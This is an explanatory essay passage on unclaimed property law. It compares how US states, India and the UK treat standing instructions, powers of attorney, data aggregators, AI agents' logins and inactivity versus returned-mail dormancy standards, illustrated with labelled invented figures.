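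An unchanged transfer can even be slight evidence that the owner is absent, because attentive owners sometimes raise, reduce or cancel a transfer and dead owners can't. If relatives rarely closed accounts, so that 95 in 100 absent owners' transfers were still running, the odds that the owner is present would fall to 17 to 1.

The best argument for the renewed-decision reading is that someone who sets up a monthly transfer wants the money to move without having to do anything, so a law that requires her to act anyway defeats the purpose. She is also using the account. A Law360 article argues that there is little logic in taking an account "simply because all of the activities that are occurring are automated in nature". It adds that doing so could seriously disrupt a customer's affairs, since the payments would stop.

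The California Community Banking Network described a typical case to the committee. Many customers of small banks have a second account and set up recurring transfers between it and their main one. They know about the second account and rely on it, but may never deal directly with the bank that holds it. In the invented figures above, 19 in 20 owners were present before anyone looked at the transfers. If the real proportion is similar, a state that counts transfers as owner activity will usually be right that the owner is present, even though the transfers are very weak evidence of it.

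The single-act reading gives the right result for an owner who has died, because her account passes into custody, where her heirs can find it. It gives the wrong result for a living owner who is content to leave the arrangement running. The renewed-decision reading handles that owner correctly, but it makes no sense for the dead owner, who can't decide anything. A bank that relies on it will treat her as an active customer until the money runs out.

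One of these mistakes is easier to correct than the other. If a bank applying a rule like Iowa's wrongly treats a contented owner as missing, it must try to contact her before handing over the account, and one reply corrects the mistake, though some owners in California did not reply. If a bank applying California's rule wrongly treats a dead owner as active, it has no reason to write to anyone. The single-act reading is therefore better for finding out whether an owner is still there. The renewed-decision reading makes more sense as a policy of not bothering living customers, which is how its supporters in California mostly defended it.

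Both readings also group together transactions that differ as evidence, because some would stop sooner than others if the owner were gone. An employer soon stops paying someone who no longer turns up, so a wage deposit in June is good evidence that the account's owner was alive and working shortly before, though weaker evidence that she remembers the account. A mortgage payment, which California's list gives the same weight, can continue until the money runs out or the mortgage is paid off.

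The choice of reading matters even more for AI agents, because almost everything an agent does follows from earlier instructions. On the renewed-decision reading, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes would show operator activity 48 times a day, and an agent that could pay its own bills would never count as operator-less. On the single-act reading, the test would count time from the operator's last instruction. That would identify agents whose operators have died or forgotten them, but it would also wrongly count Hu and Fangting's satisfied operator as absent, though he collects his surplus every Friday and simply changes nothing.

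### Reinvested dividends and Delaware's tax form

Ticking a box for dividend reinvestment is a standing instruction, as is setting up a monthly transfer from a savings account. The Uniform Act counts the transfers as owner activity but not the reinvestments. The official comment gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a reinvested dividend never leaves the account, so no other bank or person has to send or receive anything, and the owner is less likely to notice it.

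The act counts an electronic dividend payment into a shareholder's bank account as a sign of interest in the shares, but does not count a reinvested dividend. A shareholder who was paid electronically is therefore still treated as showing interest after she dies, as long as the payments continue. The difference matters less because, under the Uniform Act, the period for shares starts only after mail to the owner is returned.

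Delaware treats both shareholders alike. Its list of signs includes neither reinvestment nor electronic payment. But for mutual fund and brokerage accounts, section 1136(e) of its statute, as published by Counsel Stack, counts the mailing of a Form 1099 (a report of the year's investment income) as "an indication of the owner's interest in the property" if the postal service does not return the form.

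This protects a patient investor, who can leave a fund alone for twenty years as long as she keeps her address up to date. Delaware counts each form from the fund company that reaches her address as a sign of her interest in the fund, so in effect it tests only whether the address works. If she dies and her husband stays in the house, each form that reaches him still counts as a sign of her interest.

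The wording also refers to a mailed form that the United States Postal Service does not return, so an investor who chose to receive tax forms electronically would seem to lose the protection. She can make up for this by logging in to read the form, since accessing the account is on Delaware's ordinary list.

### Premium loans and self-renewing deposits

Unlike a monthly transfer, an automatic premium loan is triggered by the policyholder's failure to act, because it covers a premium she missed. Suppose a woman with a $100,000 life policy dies in May 2022. Her $1,200 premium is due each January, and the policy has a cash value of $6,000. Ignoring interest, loans cover the premiums from January 2023 to January 2027. In January 2028 there is nothing left to borrow, and the insurer's records show a policy that lapsed because the customer stopped paying.

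The Uniform Act's rule on these loans, which Arizona and Wisconsin also have, prevents that result. She died before the cash value ran out, so the insurer owes the proceeds to her beneficiaries. The insurer may still not know that she has died, however. The three-year period starts when the insurer learns of the death, or when she would have reached the highest age in the mortality table behind the policy, whichever is earlier.

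The rule covers only loans and similar provisions in the policy itself. If the woman's bank had paid her premiums by standing instruction, each payment would have been "payment of a premium", which counts as a sign of owner activity under section 210(b)(6). In both cases a dead woman's money pays for the policy without anyone's attention, but only the payments from her bank count as owner activity.

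Self-renewing deposits show a similar inconsistency. A certificate of deposit pays a fixed rate for a set term, and many renew for another term if the customer does nothing. Under the Uniform Act, a renewal postpones the start of the dormancy period only if the customer consented at about the time of the renewal, so consent in the original paperwork does not count. But under the act's section 210(b)(5), consent of any age is enough for a monthly transfer. The act therefore follows the single-act reading for renewals and the renewed-decision reading for transfers.

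Arizona also lets an owner consent to renewals when opening the account, and the original account agreement is enough to prove that consent. If a customer opens a one-year certificate in June 2020, signs an agreement that lets the bank renew it every year, and then goes silent, the Uniform Act presumes the certificate abandoned in June 2024, three years after its first maturity. In Arizona, each renewal moves the maturity date forward by a year, so the three years never run out while the bank keeps renewing.

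The Uniform Act's approach to renewals is more useful for telling whether an owner is still there, because it focuses on the moment when the old instruction expires and the owner is asked for a new decision. An owner who replies has clearly acted. If she doesn't reply, her silence is more informative than it would be under a monthly transfer with no end date, which never gives her a specific occasion to respond.

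### The definitions in India and the United Kingdom

The Reserve Bank of India has addressed standing instructions more directly than most US states. Its circular *Inoperative Accounts /Unclaimed Deposits in Banks* (2024), which took effect on 1 April 2024, distinguishes "customer induced" from "bank induced" transactions. A savings or current account becomes inoperative after more than two years without a customer-induced transaction. A financial transaction is customer induced if it was "initiated by or done at the behest of the account holder", even if the bank or a third party carries it out.

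The Reserve Bank of India anticipated accounts whose only activity is a standing instruction or an automatic renewal, and told banks to treat these transactions as customer induced. This rule adopts the renewed-decision reading. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) draft directions for payments banks, published for comment, repeat the definitions and again list standing instructions.

The Indian list includes events that no account holder initiates in the ordinary sense, such as dividends, tax refunds and government benefit payments. Interest on a fixed-term deposit counts, but interest on the savings account itself does not, because it is bank induced, as are charges and taxes. The list also includes electronic road tolls, which are better evidence than most of the others because somebody has to be driving the car, even if it isn't the account holder.

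Indian banks must also contact the holder before classifying an account as inoperative. They must review accounts at least once a year and write to any holder whose account has had no customer-induced transaction for more than a year. A holder who replies and explains the inactivity gets another year to use the account. The balance moves to a central fund only after ten years. But a bank need not send that first letter while a standing instruction is running, so a dead customer's monthly payment can prevent the inquiry that might have revealed the death.

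The United Kingdom's period is much longer. Under section 10 of its 2008 statute, an account is dormant if it has been open for 15 years without any transaction "by or on the instructions of the holder of the account". A bank that makes a monthly payment under a standing order is acting on the holder's instructions, and the section does not limit how old those instructions may be. So on the natural reading, a standing order keeps the account from becoming dormant, but interest that the bank adds on its own initiative does not. Wages are harder to classify because the employer makes the payment, but the employee told the employer where to send it.

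Under the British definition, an account is also not dormant if the customer told the bank not to write to her and that instruction was in force at any time during the 15 years. A single instruction can therefore protect an account for years, even though it leaves the bank less able to discover that the customer has died.

Banks take part in the British scheme voluntarily, so they need not include every account that meets the definition of dormant. According to the official notes to the *Dormant Bank and Building Society Accounts Act 2008* (2008), a bank may leave out such an account because the customer has written to the bank or uses another account there.

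The UK tax authority's guidance, *Other tax rules on corporate finance*, describes the same test differently, defining dormancy as 15 years of "no customer-initiated contact". A phone call to ask about the balance would keep an account active under that wording but not under the statute, because it is contact without a transaction. A standing order from 2008 keeps the account active under the statute but probably not under the guidance, because the customer has not initiated contact since setting it up.

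## Acts by representatives and by software with the owner's password

Many owners have someone else handle their accounts. A daughter pays her mother's bills, or a lawyer writes to the bank for a client in hospital. Section 210(c) of the 2016 Uniform Act presumes that an act by "an agent or other representative" of the apparent owner is on the owner's behalf, unless the representative is the holder itself. The Uniform Law Commission wrote in its comment that it wanted to clarify that owners can show interest through someone else.

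The presumption in section 210(c) applies only if the holder has some reason to treat the person as a representative, so it does not cover a former husband who phones with the right account number. The act must also be one that would count if the owner had done it herself. Evidence can rebut the presumption. If a bookkeeper with signing authority writes checks to herself, proof of the theft would show she was not acting for the owner. Until someone discovers the theft, her withdrawals keep the account active, even though an owner who read the statements would probably have noticed them.

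Andrews (2021), in *Industry Spotlight*, warns banks that link their customers' accounts about powers of attorney, which authorise one person to act for another. The representative's activity on his own account should not preserve the account of the person who granted the power. She gives a similar warning about joint accounts. If a brother and sister share an account and each has another alone, the brother's activity on his own account can preserve the shared one, but it should not then preserve his sister's own account.

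### The exception for the holder

The official comment does not explain why section 210(c) leaves out the holder. The likely reason is that holders often act as their customers' representatives, and could otherwise use their own acts to keep an account from being presumed abandoned. Suppose a broker manages a $300,000 portfolio at its own discretion for 1% a year. If its trades counted as the client's, one trade every two years would prevent that presumption indefinitely, and the broker would go on collecting about $3,000 a year even if the client had died.

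The exception removes only the presumption. If the client phones the broker to ask for a trade, the call is itself a sign of interest, as long as the broker makes a record of it.

According to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Asset Escheatment Prevention*, a Wells Fargo patent application describes software that would find an account in its dormancy period and ask the customer to prove her identity. If she then agreed, the software would automatically perform some action, such as a transfer to another account, to produce "owner-generated activity". The examiner rejected all 20 claims in a first, non-final decision, for reasons unrelated to unclaimed property law. Under the uniform text, the transfer would add little, because the bank would make it as the customer's representative. Her reply would be enough, since it is a record she sent the bank about her account.

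### Outsiders who speak with the owner

Under section 210(d), an outsider's contact with the owner does not count as owner activity unless a record of it shows that she knew of her right to the property. An accountant's notes would meet this condition if they recorded that a client asked whether to sell a particular fund, but not if they said only that the two "discussed her finances."

Meeting the condition may not be enough. Section 210(d) only excludes contacts, and the catch-all in section 210(b) requires an action that demonstrates the owner's knowledge "to the holder", so the fund company would probably have to see the accountant's notes.

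The two subsections together can favour the weaker evidence. Suppose a woman's cousin has her power of attorney but has not spoken to her for six years. If he phones the bank about her account, section 210(c) presumes that he is acting for her. Her neighbour had coffee with her yesterday and heard her complain about the interest rate on the same account. The neighbour has much better evidence that she is alive and remembers the account, but section 210(d) disregards their conversation unless there is a record of it.

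### Powers of attorney after the owner's death

A representative's authority normally ends when the person who granted it dies, but it may not end immediately. Under section 3.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, the authority ends only when the representative has notice of the death. For a bank or other third party, it ends when that party has notice. Even after losing actual authority, the representative may keep *apparent authority*, which lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe that he is still authorised.

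Suppose a widow gives her nephew a power of attorney over her savings account. She last visits the bank on 4 March 2021 and dies abroad on 20 May 2021, but he doesn't learn of her death until February 2023. On 10 June each year from 2021 to 2024, he pays the rent on her storage unit from the account. He has actual authority for the first two payments but not for the last two, though the bank doesn't know of the death and has no reason to doubt him.

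All four payments look the same in the bank's records. If the bank counts them all, the three-year dormancy period ends on 10 June 2027. If only the authorised payments count, it ends on 10 June 2025, and if nothing after the widow's death counts, it ends on 4 March 2024.

Older law would have supported the earliest date. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, the court held that an act under a power of attorney was void because the man who granted the power had died, even though the other party had no notice. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the previous edition of the Restatement also ended authority at death even without notice, with some exceptions. The newer rule is fairer to people who act honestly. Arizona has a similar rule for durable powers of attorney, which survive the owner's incapacity. Under the Arizona Legislature's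 *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, what a representative does in good faith without knowing of the death generally binds the dead person's successors.

But these rules were written to settle who should bear the loss when someone acts on a power that death has ended, not whether an owner is alive. Section 210(c) makes them relevant to that second question almost by accident.

Illinois has enacted sections 210(c) and (d) and also has a rule for deceased owners. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Deceased Owner*, a rule of the state's unclaimed property administrator, a dead owner cannot indicate interest, but heirs, executors, others with a right to the property, and their representatives can. For most property, the dormancy period also shortens to two years from the owner's last indication of interest. The widow's account would therefore be presumed abandoned on 4 March 2023,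 unless the nephew was also her heir, in which case his payments could count as his own indications of interest.

The Illinois rule helps only once somebody tells the bank that the owner has died. It gives holders no new duty to find out about deaths, and it waives interest and penalties for a holder that reports late because it did not know of one. New York also corrects the start of the dormancy period afterwards. Under the New York State Comptroller's *Annual notification to Corporations*, the period starts on the date of death if the holder can confirm the death, and otherwise on the date of the last owner-generated activity.

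### An adviser trading for a silent client

Suppose an investor gives an independent adviser discretion over her account at a broker. She last speaks to him in 2018, and he rebalances her portfolio every quarter. The broker is the holder, so the exception in section 210(c) does not apply to the adviser. The law presumes that he trades on her behalf, even though he, like a broker managing the account, would earn a fee for as long as it stays open.

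The representative's authority has probably not ended. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when he should reasonably conclude that his client would no longer agree to his acting for her. A client who hires someone so that she can stop thinking about her investments does not withdraw her agreement by staying silent.

The result in Illinois depends on who or what makes the trades. The law presumes securities abandoned no later than five years after the owner's last sign of interest, even if none of her mail comes back. The Illinois General Assembly's *Apparent Owner Interest*, another of the administrator's rules, does not count "automatic portfolio rebalancing" as a sign of interest, but it includes the presumption about representatives. If software rebalances the account, the period that began in 2018 ends in 2023. If the adviser makes the same trades himself, each one appears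 to restart the period, even though it is very little evidence about the owner.

The same Illinois rule counts an owner's meeting or other interaction with a financial adviser about the account, which is a better sign of interest in this situation. The broker could ask the adviser when he last heard from the client and use that date instead of the date of the adviser's last trade.

### Authority to act and evidence of presence

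Section 210(c) treats two questions in the cases above as one. The first is whether the representative had authority to bind the owner. The second is whether his act is evidence that she still exists and knows about the property.

A representative's authority depends on what the owner did in the past, and it need not weaken with time. Under New Hampshire's statute on powers of attorney, published by the New Hampshire General Court, a representative can generally use his authority until it terminates, however long ago the owner signed the document. A power signed in 1998 can still be fully valid in 2026, although it becomes weaker evidence every year that the owner is alive.

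A representative's authority can also end while the owner is still active. If the widow had phoned her bank to cancel her nephew's power of attorney, the call would have ended his authority and proved that she was alive and attending to her account.

A representative's act is stronger evidence that the owner is alive if the representative would have stopped acting once she died. A carer who lives with the owner would soon know of her death, and an honest one would stop using her account. An adviser who hears from his clients once a decade could keep managing the account for years after the owner died.

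There is still a good argument for section 210(c). An owner with advanced dementia may no longer know that her account exists, but if her son manages it under a durable power of attorney, handing it to the state would help nobody. The 2016 Act also relies on representatives for accounts that adults manage for children. The holder writes to the custodian, and the child may never have heard of the account. In these cases, the test is effectively whether a responsible person is looking after the property, and a conscientious representative meets it.

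Some rules do require a check on the owner herself. A draft revision of the Illinois rules describes an extra check for certain long-term, tax-advantaged accounts, such as health savings accounts. If the owner has shown no interest for three years, the holder must try to contact her in the tenth year after the account was opened, to ensure that she is "both alive and aware of the account". But a representative's act counts as the owner's here too, so an adviser's trade in the ninth year could cancel the check.

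Under section 3.04 of the Restatement of Agency, if a person cannot delegate an act, a representative's performance of it does not count as the person's own. A legislature that wanted evidence of the owner's presence could therefore require her to give some signs of activity personally, with an exception for owners who have lost capacity. The Uniform Law Commission chose to let owners delegate all the signs.

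### Aggregators that use the customer's password

Apps that show all of a person's accounts in one place usually get the data through a *data aggregator*, such as Plaid or Finicity. In the older method, *screen scraping*, the customer hands over her username and password, and a program logs in to her bank's website and copies what it finds. Julian Alcazar and Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed write that the bank then can't tell whether the accountholder, an authorised company or a fraudster has logged in. Years earlier, *Appendix D* of the US bank examiners' e-banking handbook had similarly warned that shared passwords weaken a website's record keeping, because the site may not be able to identify the true user.

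These logins can continue after the customer loses interest in the app. Alcazar and Hayashi note that deleting an app from a phone does not necessarily withdraw its permission, and data collection may continue without the customer's knowledge.

Accessing an account is a sign of interest under section 210(b)(4) of the 2016 Act, but only as an example of "activity directed by an apparent owner". No US statute, regulator or court appears to have settled whether a program's login qualifies, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

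One argument for counting a login by the owner's budgeting app as her own activity is that the program is only her tool. Powell, in an article on agency law and artificial intelligence, reads the Restatement as treating computer programs as mere instrumentalities of the people who use them. On that view, the app's login is no different from one she makes through her web browser. But she operates the browser each time she uses it, whereas she may have set up the app in 2019 and forgotten it. As with a standing instruction, she directed the activity once, and the legal question would be whether she is still directing it.

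Section 210(c) is another route. A program is not a person, so it would not normally qualify as a representative, but the company that runs it might. The Restatement requires a representative to act on the other person's behalf and under her control, and both must agree to this. An aggregator's contract with its users might create such a relationship, and if it did, the law would presume that each nightly login was on the customer's behalf.

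Under the Utah Legislature's *Unclaimed Property Modifications* (2026), an "owner" includes a person's legal representative, and the definition of "person" includes "an instrumentality". That word almost certainly refers to government bodies, as it does in the uniform text, though a very literal reader could combine it with the Restatement and conclude that software is a person in Utah.

In the uniform text, the rule on stored-value cards comes closest to covering acts by software. A card's dormancy period restarts after a review of the balance "by or on behalf of the apparent owner". An app that checks a prepaid card's balance every night at the owner's request fits those words quite well.

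The best argument against counting these logins is that Illinois excludes automatic administrative activity and accepts only administrative activity that is "authenticated owner-initiated". A program's login at three every morning could fairly be called automatic. But the same rule lists access through the holder's website as a sign of interest and makes no exception for software. Its examples of automatic activity, such as rebalancing and system conversions, are all things a holder's own systems might do. Iowa's requirement that the owner prove her identity at the time would not settle whether these logins count either, because the program supplies the correct password every time.

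Newer laws repeat the older wording. Virginia's 2026 statute on cryptocurrency and similar accounts, *Intangible property held within a digital asset account* (Code of Virginia), counts "electronically accessing" the account as an act of ownership if the owner does it. Alston & Bird's *What's UP with Recent Unclaimed Property Digital Assets Legislation?* (2026) reviews this law alongside new ones in Alabama, Utah and Maine. It discusses definitions, dormancy standards, notices and the sale of assets, but not software that logs in for the owner.

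The instructions that one broker gives its partners come closest to a practitioner's answer. DriveWealth holds investment accounts for customers of other companies' apps and relies on those companies to report when a customer was last active. DriveWealth's *Escheatments* counts "any user engagement" as activity, including logging in to the app or activity on linked bank accounts, and suggests daily or weekly updates. In its sample update, the only information about the activity is a date. If a partner reported every transaction on a linked bank account, a dead customer's automatic mortgage payment could make her DriveWealth account look active.

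### AI agents with access to the account

Customers are now giving AI agents access too. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that a login to move money might come from the customer's own AI agent, and the bank has to decide whether to trust it. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion article also in American Banker, describes a hypothetical assistant that checks a customer's balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings.

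No statute, regulator or court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's login counts as owner activity. The arguments are largely the same as for aggregators, which mostly read data. But an AI agent with access to the customer's email could also write to the bank about her account, change her address or vote her shares, each of which would count under section 210(b) if she did it herself. The agent might even answer a letter asking whether she still wants the account.

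If the law counts logins by software that an owner set up as the owner's own activity, daily logins can hide her death indefinitely, because each one restarts the dormancy period. Monthly payments out of the account would eventually empty it and stop, but logins don't reduce the balance. A change of password might stop an aggregator, but an AI agent that can read the woman's email might reset the password and carry on.

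Software logins also make logins by people weaker evidence that the owner is present. In the invented figures used earlier, 60 in 100 present owners and 1 in 100 absent ones showed a login, so a login turned odds of 19 to 1 that the owner was present into 1,140 to 1. Suppose that 30 in 100 present owners have a program that logs in for them, that 20 in 100 absent owners have one still running, and that these logins are independent of the others. If the bank can't tell the two kinds apart, it will see at least one login for 72 in 100 present owners and 20.8 in 100 absent ones. A login then raises the odds only to about 66 to 1.

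Banks can avoid much of this loss by recording the two separately, which newer technology makes easier. Many aggregators now connect through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel built for software, so the customer no longer has to give each app her password. The bank could then count the day she proved her identity and approved the connection, and disregard the program's later visits. Illinois already treats automatic payments this way, counting the owner's initial authorisation but not the payments that follow.

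That does not help when a customer gives an AI agent her password. Akoya (2026), a data-sharing company with an interest in replacing password sharing, warns that such agents query accounts continuously and leave no record of what the customer authorised. A bank might recognise a program that logs in at the same minute every night, but an AI agent that logs in at irregular hours, reads a statement and moves $50 would be much harder to distinguish from the customer.

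## Silence compared with lost contact

An investor who buys a fund and leaves it alone for ten years gives the fund company no sign of interest. States disagree about whether to presume from her silence alone that she has abandoned the fund. An *inactivity standard* starts the dormancy period at the owner's last act, even if mail still reaches her, while a *returned-mail standard* starts it only when mail to her comes back undelivered.

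The 2016 Uniform Act applies an inactivity standard to ordinary bank deposits and a returned-mail standard to shares. The current dispute is mainly about shares and funds, because investors often have good reasons to do nothing for years. Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder relations, says that companies, states and auditors used to rely on returned mail for shares, but that more states are moving to an inactivity standard.

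### What each standard gets wrong

A standard can lead the state to presume an account abandoned when it isn't, or to leave it with the holder after the owner has gone. The table shows when each standard produces these errors. "Activity" here means activity that the state accepts as a sign of the owner.

| | Records show activity | Records show silence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner present | Both standards correctly leave the account alone. | The inactivity standard wrongly presumes abandonment. The returned-mail standard doesn't, as long as her mail arrives. |
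| Owner gone | Both standards wrongly leave the account alone. | The inactivity standard correctly presumes abandonment. The returned-mail standard does so only if her mail comes back. |

If the records still show activity after the owner has gone, that activity probably comes from a standing instruction, a representative or a program with her password. The two standards differ only when the records show no activity.

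The invented figures used earlier show how large that difference could be. At odds of 19 to 1 that the owner is present, 10,000 accounts include 9,500 whose owners are present and 500 whose owners are gone. Within three years, 60% of the present owners log in, and someone else uses the password in 1% of the other 500 accounts. If logins are the only activity, 4,295 accounts are presumed abandoned under an inactivity standard. Of these, 3,800 have present owners, so nearly nine in ten of the presumptions are wrong.

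Suppose also that mail comes back for 3% of the silent owners who are present, mostly because they have moved, and for 40% of those who are absent. Under a returned-mail standard, 312 accounts are then presumed abandoned, including 114 whose owners are present. But this standard misses 302 of the 500 absent owners, while the inactivity standard misses only 5.

On these figures, the inactivity standard is better only if missing an absent owner is more than about 12 times as harmful as wrongly presuming that a present owner has abandoned her account. The letters that holders must send before a transfer would lower that threshold, because some of the 3,800 owners would reply.

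### What delivered mail proves

An unreturned letter shows only that the address still accepts mail, as with Delaware's tax forms. This may do no harm if the owner has died and her widower keeps her fund statements, knows what they are and inherits the fund. But if the next tenant throws the statements away, her heirs may never learn of the fund.

Returned mail also can't serve as evidence if the holder never sends any. For retirement accounts, the Uniform Law Commission therefore added a step for owners who receive no paper mail. The holder must email the owner within two years of her last sign of interest. If the email fails, or she doesn't answer within 30 days, the holder must promptly try to reach her by post. The three-year dormancy period can start only if the post office then returns a letter, so the rule still misses a dead owner if mail is still delivered to her old address.

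Delivered email is weaker evidence than delivered post, because a mailbox can accept messages for years without anyone opening it. This matters for AI agents because hosting companies are likely to contact the agents' operators by email. A bounced message would be more informative inside a company that closes employees' mailboxes when they leave. If a departing employee left an agent running, its alerts to him might start to bounce, though somebody would still have to notice.

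### The case against inactivity rules

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents US fund companies, is the most active opponent of inactivity rules. ICI's *States Should Not Mistake Long-Term Investing for Abandonment* describes an investor with $50,000 in fund shares who reinvests her dividends and keeps her address up to date. The state takes the shares and sells them, and she may recover only the $50,000. At 7% a year, the shares would have grown to more than $98,000 in ten years.

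The size of that loss depends on her not noticing the sale for ten years. If she had claimed the money after one year, she would have lost $3,500. If the market had fallen in the meantime, the sale would have saved her money. But she didn't choose to sell, and an investor who rarely looks at her account is likely to notice late.

*States Are Abusing Abandoned-Property Funds to Plug Budget Shortfalls* (Salmon, 2018), an article for ICI, describes a man in North Carolina who regularly visited the local bank where he had an investment account. The bank failed to record his visits, treated the account as abandoned and handed it to the state. While the state had custody, the account received a capital gains distribution of $30,000, which he could not recover. The inactivity standard failed here because the bank's records left out his activity. A returned-mail standard might have protected him.

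Georgeson warns of a similar gap in shareholder records. If a company uses one contractor to collect shareholders' votes and another to keep the share register, the second may never record a vote as a sign of the shareholder's interest.

Salmon's other case is a man in Texas who was making regular payroll contributions to a fund. The state treated his account as abandoned because it did not count automated activity as contact, even though payroll contributions, like wage deposits, are fairly good evidence that someone is alive.

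Business groups want states to accept weaker evidence too. In a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) published in July, a coalition of these groups complains that states increasingly disregard the direct deposit and reinvestment of dividends. The coalition calls these clear signs of an owner's interest, but both can continue after the owner dies.

### Senator Warren's letter

The dispute reached Congress on 15 April 2026, when Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the National Association of Unclaimed Property Administrators. She argued that inactivity standards and shorter dormancy periods together undermine the common and often prudent strategy of buying investments and holding them (Warren 2026).

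Her figures show that states hold a great deal of other people's money, but not how much of it they took by mistake. States returned $4.49 billion to owners in 2024, while the roughly $70 billion they held in 2023 had accumulated over decades. Comparing each year's returns with the same year's intake would be more useful, though it still wouldn't show which transfers were mistakes.

Warren also reports that 17 jurisdictions shortened their dormancy periods for banking property between 2004 and 2020, but her main complaint is about investments. The states' total holdings grew from an estimated $20 billion in 2002 to $70 billion in 2023, or about 6% a year. Inflation and rising asset prices would account for some of that growth even if no state had changed its rules.

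One of the lawsuits she cites concerns a different kind of mistake. She describes it as a claim that Delaware seized stocks without alerting their rightful owner. *Federal Scrutiny of State Escheat Practices Intensifies* (Criscuolo and Kashawlic, 2026) identifies the owner as Rene Correa Borquez, a Chilean national who died in 2006. His heirs allege that Delaware gave them no notice and that the roughly $2.5 million they received in 2023 was much less than the stocks were worth. They may well have a good case, but Delaware was right that the owner was gone.

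Warren asked the association for better evidence, including when each state adopted an inactivity standard and how the amount it took changed afterwards. She also asked why states had adopted that standard, and she requested a reply by 1 May.

### The administrators' case

State officials have mostly defended state custody in general. In supporting a bill on lost retirement funds, Michael Frerichs, the Illinois treasurer and president of the National Association of State Treasurers, said that state programmes have "a proven track record" of returning property (BenefitsPRO, *Bill would allow states to help recover*, 2025).

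His association made a similar argument about savings bonds. The federal government owes an estimated $26 billion on matured, unredeemed bonds, and the National Association of State Treasurers' *NAST Commends Introduction of Unclaimed Property Bill* describes the states as ready and able to return that money to its owners. A mistaken transfer does less harm if states are good at finding owners, but that doesn't show that an investor who hasn't logged in for three years is missing.

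California law depends partly on whether an owner has corresponded in writing, but it is ambiguous about what that means. Companies had generally treated mail that didn't come back as contact, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, while the State Controller's Office argues for an inactivity standard. ICI sponsored a bill, AB 2031, to write the returned-mail standard into the law. The California Bankers Association and a securities industry group supported the bill, and the committee received no timely opposition.

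The Controller's Office doesn't always favour the broader test, since it supported California's 2016 change on recurring transfers.

The best argument for an inactivity standard is that it helps identify owners who have died or forgotten their property, even if their mail is still delivered, while their heirs or new addresses are easier to trace. A fund company has little reason to look for these owners. Once the state has the property, a relative can find it through the public search engine. Otherwise, a fund that nobody in the family knew about may stay hidden for decades.

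A living owner can also meet the standard with little effort. Salmon advises investors to contact every financial institution once a year, on a memorable date such as 15 April. But owners have to know about the rule to follow that advice. Georgeson says most shareholders don't realise that their shares can go to the state, and that investors who "set it and forget it" may not open the warning letter.

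### Florida's inactivity rule

Florida adopted an inactivity standard for securities in 2024 and softened it two years later. ICI says the 2024 change brought the state more than $1 billion in additional assets, "much of it prematurely". ICI doesn't say how much was premature, or how it distinguished premature transfers from justified ones.

Some of the additional money presumably belonged to owners who had died or forgotten their accounts, since an inactivity standard is best at finding them. Switching to an inactivity standard can also produce a one-off surge, because the accounts of owners who have been silent for many years all become reportable at about the same time. But the invented figures above suggest that ICI could easily be right about "much of it". If most investors are present and many of them are silent, most of the accounts that an inactivity standard catches will belong to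 present owners.

Governor Ron DeSantis signed the amendment on 26 June 2026. Pepper (2026), in *Legislative Alert*, summarises the new rule, under which the law presumes that securities are abandoned on the earliest of three dates:

- three years after mail to the owner comes back
- five years after the owner's last contact
- two years after the owner's death, if the holder has evidence of it

The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) gives the previous inactivity period as three years and calls the bill's effect on state revenue indeterminate. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill on the floor, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1452* (2026). But the bill also covered hurricane inspections, bail bonds and funeral licensing, so the votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought about silent investors.

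The amendment also protects silent owners whom the holder can locate. The wording that the Florida Senate (2026) adopted in March requires a holder to check its records against commercial databases for new addresses and possible deaths. The holder is treated as knowing where an owner is if it sends her at least one message a year that isn't returned and she shows interest at least once every ten years, for example by replying to an alert or cashing a dividend. Automatic deposits, reinvestments and other recurring transactions that the holder initiates are not enough on their own to show interest.

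The list of signs also mentions "authenticated third-party account servicing software", which might describe the apps and data aggregators that log in for customers. But the list gives this software as an example of "owner-initiated activity", so a program that logs in every night without the owner's involvement may not count.

The new law is hard to apply when an owner's mail comes back. Under the general rule, the state takes custody three years after that. The provision on known locations allows ten years, and in the Senate's wording it applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the section. Pepper treats it as an exception for holders that check their records against outside data. On that reading, property whose owner has lost touch with the broker could stay out of state custody for ten years instead of three because the broker checks its records. The longer delay makes sense for a contented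 investor at a known address, but it does little to help an owner nobody can find.

### Measuring abandonment independently

Florida's total can't show how many transfers were mistakes, because the state's own rule determined which accounts the total included. The same problem limits research that relies on state databases, such as Mommaerts and Mukherjee's (2019) estimate of how much retirement money goes unclaimed. They found that 3% of retirees had an unclaimed retirement account, worth $550 on average, and estimated that there were 70,000 such accounts nationally in 2016, worth $38 million in total. They consider these figures probable lower bounds.

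The 3% and the 70,000 must measure different things, since 70,000 is 3% of only about 2.3 million people, and the United States has tens of millions of retirees. Both figures cover only accounts that reached the states, so they leave out forgotten accounts that still look active. They may also include accounts whose owners knew about them but did nothing.

Retirement accounts offer a better test of abandonment than ordinary silence, because US tax law requires the owners of many such accounts to start withdrawing money at a certain age and penalises those who don't. Mukherjee and Mommaerts explain in *Lost and Found* that an account could become unclaimed two to five years after the owner reached age 70½ without making the required withdrawal. The exact period depended on the state.

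A missed withdrawal is more informative than a missing login, because a present owner has a strong reason to make the withdrawal. In the invented figures, three years without a login reduce the odds that the owner is present from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Suppose that 95 in 100 present owners make the required withdrawal, and that somebody else arranges it for 1 in 100 absent owners. A missed withdrawal then reduces the odds from 19 to 1 to about even, which is still far from proof that the owner is absent. The test also can't identify a 45-year-old who has forgotten an account from an old job, because the law doesn't yet require her to withdraw anything.

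### Who gains from a broad test

States gain money when the test counts too much property as abandoned. Some use unclaimed funds, and Delaware still takes in more than half a billion dollars a year, according to ICI. In Ohio, owners sued to stop the state from using unclaimed funds to help build a football stadium. Criscuolo and Kashawlic write that some states pay outside auditors a share of what they recover, which gives the auditors a reason to favour broad rules too.

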